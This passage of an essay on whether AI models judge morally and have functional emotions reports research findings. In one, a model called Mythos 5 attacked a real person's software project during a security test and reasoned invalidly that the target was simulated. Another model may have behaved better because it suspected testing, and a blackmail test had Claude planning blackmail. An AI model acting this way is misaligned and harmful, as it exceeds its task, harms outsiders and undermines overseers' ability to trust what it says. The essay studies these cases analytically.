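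All these experiments treat a model's answers or actions as evidence of how it judges, but a model's actions can differ from its answers. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation where the model could do no damage. When they gave the model more evidence that its target was a real outsider, it was more likely to say, in answer to a separate question, that an attack would harm a real person and go beyond its task, but it carried out the attack just as often. They found this kind of gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models they compared. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly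 because it suspected that someone was testing its conduct.

This may be less of a problem for the argument from motivation than it looks. Mythos 5 seems to resemble the prison guard who calls his own jokes cruel and tells them anyway, but it said that the attack was harmful and outside its task, which isn't quite the same as judging it wrong. It also said so in a separate run, and during the attacks themselves the models often wrote nothing about harm. They may be more like a man who would say, if asked, that drivers should look out for cyclists, but who forgets about them when he is late.

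When Mythos 5 did discuss the target, it often gave bad arguments that the person was a simulated part of the test. For example, it inferred from a file meant for AI coding assistants that the project's owner was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the convenient conclusion that the target wasn't real. They call this motivated reasoning. Greene described a similar pattern in his friend Alice, whose reasons for liking her dates always happened to favour the tall ones.

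Järviniemi and colleagues report no measurement of emotion vectors, so we don't know whether anything like desperation was involved in these rationalisations. People who want to keep feeling out of ethics usually blame feeling for such rationalisations, but training a model to complete difficult tasks might be enough to bias its reasoning towards whatever lets it continue. The researchers suggest a related possibility, that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well worked better for direct questions than for long, hard tasks. If either explanation is right, a judge without emotions could still be biased.

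### Representing an emotion and having one

In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first became active when Claude read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about the affair. It became active again when Claude was planning the blackmail. Because the vector also represents other people's desperation, its activity alone doesn't show that Claude is desperate.

The "desperate" vector changes what Claude does, whereas understanding jealousy doesn't usually make a novelist act jealously. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it speaks and acts like a person influenced by an emotion, and that its representations of emotion concepts cause this. They stress that this doesn't imply any subjective experience. They also found no lasting pattern of activity that corresponds to the assistant's mood. The vectors mostly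 represent whatever emotion matters for the next few words, although the model can look back at earlier ones.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think that even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. They don't require an emotion to involve a body or conscious feeling, but they do expect it to involve interpreting a situation flexibly and reorganising how the whole system works, as when fear narrows people's attention, speeds up their decisions and prepares them to run. They see some evidence of flexible interpretation in Claude but not of reorganisation, because the model's structure is the same whatever it is processing. They also object that the same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity in different people and situations, so a constant "fear" vector looks more like the concept of fear than like fear.

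Their second objection is weaker than it looks, because the constancy comes partly from the method. Averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single vector, however much the stories differ. They are right that nobody has shown reorganisation, but a fixed structure doesn't rule it out. A language model draws on different earlier words depending on the text it is processing, so researchers could test whether adding the "afraid" vector makes it draw more on words about threats and less on other words.

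Claude's response to the Tylenol overdose is something like the appraisal in a human emotion, and the blackmail test shows something like the tendency to act. There is no comparable evidence that Claude feels anything, but a model may not need feelings to use some moral concepts. If judging an act unfair means judging that resentment of it would be fitting, a model could perhaps make that judgement by representing resentment and recognising what merits it, much as Vera might.

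It is harder to test whether the vectors are part of the model's moral judgements. Adding a vector can show that it influences a judgement, but it is part of the judgement only if the judgement couldn't exist without it. One test would be to remove all the emotion vectors and see whether the model can still tell a cruel joke from a kind one. But the model also uses these vectors to represent what the victim feels, so if it failed, we wouldn't know whether it had lost part of the judgement or only the information that the joke had hurt somebody.
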